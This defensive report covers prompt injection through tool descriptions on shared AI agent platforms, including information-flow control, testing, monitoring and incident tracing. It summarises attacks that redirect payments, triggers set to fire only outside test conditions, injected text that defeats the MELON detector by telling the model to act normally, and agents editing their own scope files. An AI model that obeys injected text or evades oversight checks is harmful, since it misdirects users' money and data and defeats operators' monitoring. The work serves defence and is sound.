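*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that applies this kind of rule. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. A context becomes untrusted if any of its contents are. Whatever the model writes next gets the same label as the context, because the program can't tell which parts influenced the model. Before a consequential action such as a payment, ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

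FIDES reduces the drawbacks of the rule by applying the Dual LLM pattern selectively. It replaces a tool's result with a name only if showing the result would lower the context's label. The main model can also open a stored result, but doing so makes the context untrusted.

The rules can treat each argument of a call differently, as in CaMeL, so Birch could accept an amount from the invoice but not an account number.

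FIDES can also account for how much information an answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. An operator could therefore let the main model read such an answer, for example whether an invoice is in a foreign currency, and still allow it to make a payment.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates four working environments. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them. The middle column is close to the plain low-water-mark rule:

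| Environment | Basic agent, no label checks | Basic agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

By the researchers' count, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without label checks, and none succeeded against either agent with the checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded a few successes, but the researchers reviewed these and concluded that the policies had either blocked the harmful call or permitted the action. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding text from the model wasn't enough by itself.

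The banking results are the most relevant to Birch. Label checks reduced the number of tasks the basic agent completed by more than half, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. Many of the failed tasks involved following instructions in a file. Once the agent had read the file, the rule blocked the bank transfer requested in it. Costa and colleagues rightly count these as intended failures, since an attacker could have written the file, although users with a legitimate bill to pay might still object.

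FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks. Many of these tasks needed only tools that the policies allowed in an untrusted context, so hiding the text didn't help, and GPT-4o often handled the stored names badly. The travel score rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with OpenAI's o1. Across all four environments, FIDES beat the basic agent with label checks by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Both models are old, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes with the names, but even that couldn't complete a task that the policies forbid.

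The policies in these tests didn't check whether a call's arguments were trusted, so an agent that had planned its payment from trusted text could still have taken a false account number from an invoice. Birch would need the stricter rule for account numbers.

By design, FIDES also falls short of non-interference. Its formal guarantee for secrets covers data that passes directly into a tool call or a stored value, but not what an observer might infer from which tools the agent chooses to call. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing those leaks would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action after an agent had read anything secret.

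A more serious problem for a shared platform is that FIDES treats every tool description as trusted. Its method allows for other labels, because the model's output inherits the labels of both the conversation and the tool definitions, but Costa and colleagues mark all the definitions as trusted. The operator could mark Alder's as untrusted, but Birch's context would then be untrusted before the bookkeeper typed anything. FIDES couldn't avoid this by hiding the description from the main model, as it can with an invoice, because the model needs the description to use the converter.

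### What a tier does not certify

Moving Alder from tier 1 to tier 2 records that the operator has verified Alder's identity and that a reviewer has approved its text. It doesn't establish how Birch's model will respond to that text, since no review can cover every context where it might appear.

A verified publisher can also be compromised. An attacker who takes over Alder's account gets its tier, and one who also steals its private key can sign new definitions. Pinning would still require a new approval for those definitions, but the converter's results need no approval. A reviewer may also check the tenth update from a well-known company less carefully than a first submission from a stranger.

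Payments should therefore require a higher tier than any outside publisher can reach. Tier 2 would still be useful for actions that Birch can reverse or check, such as filing a converted invoice or drafting a payment for the bookkeeper.

Tiers are also crude, since they give Birch's bank and Alder the same standing once the operator has verified both. Costa and colleagues describe a more precise label, the set of all parties who might have written a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, the program combines their sets. Birch could then allow a payment only if

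writers(C) ⊆ {operator, Birch, Birch's bank}

where writers(C) is everyone whose text is in the context. Alder's text would fail this test whether or not the operator had verified the company. The drawback is that each tenant would have to decide whom to trust, while tiers let the operator make that decision once.

### Restricting what descriptions may contain

Because a tier can't vouch for what a description will do, the operator might limit what descriptions are allowed to contain. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, provide evidence on what such a limit would remove. They collected 1,856 tools from 100 open-source MCP servers, chosen from the most popular on GitHub, and sorted the descriptions by content:

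| Content of the tool description | Share of tools | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic function only | 65.2% | 15 tokens |
| Limits on use, such as input requirements | 27.7% | 97 tokens |
| Security guidance, such as access limits or warnings about misuse | 7.0% | 264 tokens |

One tool had an empty description. Security guidance was even rarer in parameter descriptions, at 1.8%, but 77.2% of those descriptions contained limits on use.

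The researchers want more security guidance in tool descriptions. Their system, SpellSmith, adds it automatically and also has the model review its planned calls. In tests with 792 malicious prompts designed to exploit flaws in honest servers, the attack success rate was 0.13%. But they assumed that the tool's publisher was trustworthy, which an operator can't assume about Alder. A hostile publisher could use the description to make the model less careful.

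A rule restricting tool descriptions to basic function would remove little security guidance today, because few descriptions have any. But it would remove the limits on use that help models call tools correctly. A strict length cap would have a similar effect, since the descriptions with the most guidance are the longest.

Restricting what Alder can write about would be less harmful. Alder could explain how to use its own converter, but the reviewer would reject any mention of payments, other tools, or what the agent should do after the conversion. The passage about settling foreign invoices would break that rule, however reasonable it sounded. If the converter needed security guidance, the operator could write it and place it in tier 4.

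## Testing and monitoring the boundary between tenants

An operator can put all of these defences in place and still miss a gap, such as a cache shared between tenants. It can look for gaps by testing the running platform, and Birch can run some of the tests itself from an ordinary account. No test covers every attack, so the operator also needs ways to detect attacks in progress and to work out afterwards which tenants they reached.

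### Running Birch's tasks with and without Alder

In a paired-run test of the non-interference goal, the operator gives Birch's agent the same task with and without Alder's registration and compares the results.

As long as Birch hasn't enabled the converter, the operator can compare the two contexts directly. They should match character for character, apart from details such as timestamps. Ordinary code assembles the context, so one mismatched pair is enough to reveal a fault.

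Once Birch enables the converter, the contexts differ on purpose, and the operator has to compare what the agent does:

1. It copies Birch's set-up into a test account with a simulated payment tool and a range of typical invoices.
2. It runs each task many times with Alder's description, and as many times with a plain description that the operator wrote.
3. In both conditions, a recording stands in for Alder's server, so the converter returns the same sums.
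4. It alternates between the conditions, so that a model update halfway through affects both equally.
5. A program compares which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments, above all the account numbers.

Some runs will differ by chance. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their 9,720 combinations of framework, model and attack twice with the same code and models. The verdict changed for 6.5% of the combinations, but the overall attack success rate moved by only 0.1 percentage points. A difference in rates over many runs can therefore be strong evidence of a real effect, unlike a single mismatched pair of runs.

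Suppose the agent pays the wrong account five times in 300 runs with Alder's description and never in 300 runs with the operator's. If the description made no difference, each wrong payment would be equally likely to fall in either group. The chance of all five falling in Alder's group would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If Alder's description reduced how often the agent asked for confirmation from 50% to 40%, the operator would need nearly 400 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. For a shift from 5% to 6%, the operator would need more than 8,000 runs in each condition.

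Birch can run a smaller version of this test by switching the converter on and off in a test account. But Birch can't remove Alder from the catalogue, so only the operator can test whether the registration affects tenants who never enabled the tool.

A paired-run test can also miss an attack with a narrow trigger. If Alder's description redirects only payments above €50,000, a test that uses only small invoices won't detect it. The tasks should include unusual amounts and dates. The test account should look like a real one, since a description could tell the model to behave normally when it sees obvious test data.

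### Planting markers

A marker test checks whether any text crosses the boundary. The operator plants a harmless, unique string in one tenant's account and searches for it in everything that belongs to another tenant. Each place where a string is planted, such as a memory note or a document, should have its own string, so that the operator can tell which route a leaked string took.

The search should cover the other tenant's contexts as well as its agent's answers, because a model can read a string without repeating it. An exact search will miss text that a model has summarised or encoded. Planting an invented fact, such as a supplier that doesn't exist, helps detect summarised text. The operator should also plant one marker where Birch is supposed to find it. If the search misses that marker, its other negative results can't be relied on.

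Markers can also test the opposite direction. Birch can add a fictional client to its records and ask the operator to look for that name in the calls that reach Alder's server. If its contract allows, a customer can also use two test accounts to check for leaks between tenants without touching anyone else's data.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, used a check of this kind on their own recording system. They ran three agent sessions at a time, each in its own container with its own tag, and repeated this ten times. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried a tag from a neighbouring session. This is good evidence that the logs stayed separate, but events within a session aren't independent, so the result is better read as no failures in 30 sessions.

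### What 300 clean runs can prove

If an attack succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For 300 runs,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

Now suppose the platform has 2,000 tenants, 100 of them use Alder's converter, and each of those has 200 sessions a day. At the upper limit, the number of affected sessions would be

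100 × 200 × 1% = 200 a day

After 300 clean runs, the operator can't tell whether the true number is zero or 200. To rule out more than one affected session a day with the same confidence, the operator would need about 60,000 clean runs.

Even the 1% limit may be too optimistic. If the 300 runs consist of 30 invoices tried ten times each, and the outcome depends mainly on the invoice, the operator has closer to 30 independent results, and the limit rises to about 10%. Either limit also holds only if the test resembles real use, and an attacker will look for cases the test left out.

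### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a fixed test can be badly misleading. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten dealt with prompt injection and two mainly with jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The defences used special wording in the prompt, extra training, separate filter models, or checks that depend on a secret the attacker doesn't know.

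The researchers chose an attack method for each defence and kept revising their attacks in response to the results. Some attacks came from automated search or from a model trained by trial and error, and others from a contest with more than 500 people. Most defences failed more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, rose from 2% on a standard benchmark to 96% under these attacks. Three of the four filters failed in over 90% of cases, and the fourth in 71%.

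One of the defences, MELON, resembles a paired-run test. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the results as containing an injection. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this design. When the attacker knew it, the injected text could tell the model to act normally during a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%. The operator's offline test is less exposed to this trick because both of its runs use the same request.

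Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks generous conditions, including access to the filters' confidence scores, which Alder probably wouldn't have. But the human contestants had less information and still produced hundreds of successful attacks. The study isn't evidence against designs such as CaMeL, because none of the 12 defences used rules outside the model to restrict the agent's actions.

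Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then tested seven models against an adaptive attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker used text in a tool's result to try to make the model call an unrelated tool.

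Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks by the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts in each. When Argon was also the attacker, it resisted in 87, so a perfect score against one attacker does not show that a model will resist a better one. When the attacking Argon had the full 320 attempts, the defending Argon resisted in 66 scenarios, while three models with public weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, each resisted in one.

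These results probably overstate the danger to Birch's payment, for two reasons. The target calls were harmless, so a model was probably less likely to refuse them than to refuse a theft, and the researchers had switched off the defences that Gemini runs outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on and malicious goals, an adaptive attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an older public attack succeeded in two.

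### Why a structural guarantee is worth more

A low success rate protects Birch only while the attacker has few attempts. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), filters and prompt markings on simulated agents cut the success rate of a single attempt from 62.8% to 6.6%, but an attacker with up to 25 attempts always succeeded. This is partly because the simulation assumed that the filters would weaken with repeated attempts. Without that assumption, at least one of 25 independent attempts would still succeed about 82% of the time.

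Rules enforced outside the model did much better, reducing the average harm of repeated attacks from 6.69 to 0.23 on a ten-point scale and preventing every severe action, even when the attacker controlled the model. Adding filters to those rules made single attempts less likely to succeed, but it didn't improve the worst case and caused 4.5% of harmless tasks to fail.

Under such a rule, persistence doesn't help the attacker. If the server identifies the tenant from a protected session, it returns the same tenant's records however many times the attacker rewords the request.

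This is true only if the code does what its designers intended, which testing can check. In trials, for example, Baig and colleagues found that agents could edit the file that held the session's scope. Tests can also catch a new cache that bypasses the tenant filter or an update that disables the filter. They need far fewer repetitions than tests of a model, because ordinary code usually gives the same result each time. The operator should focus instead on covering every route between tenants, and repeat the tests after each update.

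### Scanners, filters and monitors

A scanner reads tool descriptions before any agent does. King and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner on 731 sessions in which a tampered MCP server had carried out an attack, and it flagged 116 of them (15.9%). The rate was low partly because the scanner's rules look for set phrases, which an attacker can reword. The larger problem is that the attackers had altered only the code in 52 of the 82 tampered servers and left the tool lists unchanged, so no scanner of descriptions could have caught those servers.

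Results for other scanners vary widely. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), a language model that judged tool descriptions caught 85.3% of ToolHijacker's malicious descriptions on one benchmark and 78.7% on another. Nearly all the detectors missed every description from two other attack methods, although those attacks were less effective at getting a tool chosen. One detector flagged every harmless description, since these also contain instructions. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026), however, reports that trained classifiers are highly capable of spotting malicious descriptions. That is plausible for familiar attacks, but three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated were also trained classifiers.

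False alarms matter because malicious tools are rare. The scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested rejected 20 of 45 attacks and 7.2% of harmless descriptions. At those rates, in a catalogue of 10,000 tools of which 10 are malicious, it would flag four or five malicious tools and about 720 harmless ones, so a reviewer would open roughly 160 reports for each real attack. *MalTool* (2026) found a similar problem with malicious code. VirusTotal raised no false alarms but missed nearly all of it. Two of the researchers inspected 200 tools that a combined scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them.

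Filters on tool results also have difficulty detecting attacks that sound ordinary. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested his own open-source filter on three public collections of attacks. Its pattern-matching rules caught 55% to 85% of the attacks overall, but only 35% to 45% of the subtle ones hidden in other content. Adding another detector improved results on one benchmark but raised the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on harmless texts that resemble attacks.

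That detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted to it and none afterward. Munirathinam argues for combining detectors that work in different ways. In one trial, his full set caught all 20 attacks that had defeated a single detector, but the attacker had adapted only to that detector. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters didn't stop attackers who adapted to the whole stack. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, which seems right, since filters are easy to install.

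A monitor observes an agent while it works. King and colleagues recorded the files, programs and network connections that each session used, and trained detectors on these records. The detectors caught between 74.8% and 97.9% of the attacks that Cisco's scanner had missed. With its default rules, the widely used monitor Falco raised an alarm in every session, harmless or malicious, because agents routinely do things that would look suspicious on an ordinary server.

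Such records would be less useful in Birch's case because a payment to the wrong account uses the same program and connection as a payment to the right one. The monitor also has to inspect the arguments. The operator can look for patterns across tenants that no single customer can see, such as several tenants suddenly paying the same new account after enabling the same tool.

### Run-time verification on shared clusters

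Research computing has a similar problem, because agents working for different users share storage and machines. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, which gives each agent a signed list of the files, tools and network addresses it may use, along with a limit on how much data it may send. Software on each machine records what the agent does and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. The verifier can slow an agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel its credentials.

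AEGIS also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it within a set time, the verifier raises an alert. This rule detected an attack in which one hijacked agent left data in shared storage for another to send out. In a controlled test with the rule switched off, AEGIS missed the attack.

AEGIS detected all four types of attack in each of three trials, about half a second after they began. It raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions, but that is a small sample. Only one of the six harmless workflows involved more than one agent, so there is very little evidence about how often the cross-agent rule raises false alarms. On Birch's platform, where many agents read a catalogue that publishers write, the operator would have to exempt approved routes or get constant alerts.

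The experiment measured whether AEGIS detected forbidden actions and suspicious file sharing, but not how one tenant's text changed another agent's choice among permitted actions, which a paired-run test does measure. If Alder's description led Birch's agent to pay the wrong account through the permitted payment tool, AEGIS might not detect it.

Detection after half a second is also too late to prevent some harm. The median amount of data that escaped before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, which is enough for an international bank account number of at most 34 characters. A payment needs only one call, so its account number has to be checked before the call goes out.

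### Tracing an incident

Suppose Birch reports a missing payment, and the operator finds the passage about foreign invoices in Alder's description. The operator must find out which tenants' agents had that version of the description in context, what those agents did next, and what they saved. The operator can't learn this from Alder's current description, because the attacker may already have changed it back.

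King and colleagues kept four records of each session: general details such as its settings, the full transcript, the tool list as the server supplied it, and a trace of system activity. A shared platform needs somewhat more:

| Log field | What it lets the operator find |
|---|---|
| Time, tenant, user, session and identity of the agent program | Whose agent acted, even if it used another agent's credentials |
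| Version and hash of every tool definition in each context | Which sessions contained the malicious text |
| Source of every document, memory note and message in the context | Other routes by which the text arrived |
| Model version, settings and full context | What the operator needs to repeat the session |
| Every tool call, with its arguments, result and tenant filter | Wrong payments and disclosed records |
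| Every approval, with the text on the screen | What the bookkeeper agreed to |
| Every write to and read from memory, files and queues | Where the attack may have left text, and who read it |
| Hash of the previous log entry | Whether somebody has altered the log |

The host and the tool server should both record calls. Shaikh and Montaruli needed the malicious server's log because several frameworks obscured the tools' names in their transcripts, which would have hidden some successful attacks. AEGIS links its log entries with hashes, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.

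The operator can then trace the spread. It starts with every session that had the malicious definition in its context and lists what those sessions wrote afterwards. Next, it adds any session that read one of those items, lists what that session wrote, and repeats this until it finds no new sessions. The final list covers everything the definition could have influenced, which will be more than it did influence.

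One poisoned memory note can affect every later session. An SC Media article from the security company Sophos recommends treating each write to memory as a security event and logging it. After an attack, the operator can delete the affected notes or restore the tenant's memory from a copy that predates the attack. Restoring a copy is safer if the notes have been merged or summarised, but the tenant loses everything its agents have learned since the copy was made.

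If the malicious version was live for three days, the 100 tenants using the converter would have had 60,000 sessions, too many to read. The operator should first review calls that moved money or sent data out, starting with those to accounts or addresses the tenant had never used before.

The log shows that the text was present and that a payment followed, but not that the text caused the payment. To test whether it did, the operator can repeat the session many times in a test account, with and without the malicious passage. If the wrong account appears only when the passage is present, Birch has a strong case for compensation. The operator can run this test only if it kept the full context and can still run the same version of the model.

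Logs this detailed contain every tenant's private data, so they can become another way for data to pass between tenants. The operator should store each tenant's full records separately and keep only times, session numbers and hashes in the shared index. Staff can then find every session that contained Alder's description without opening Birch's invoices.
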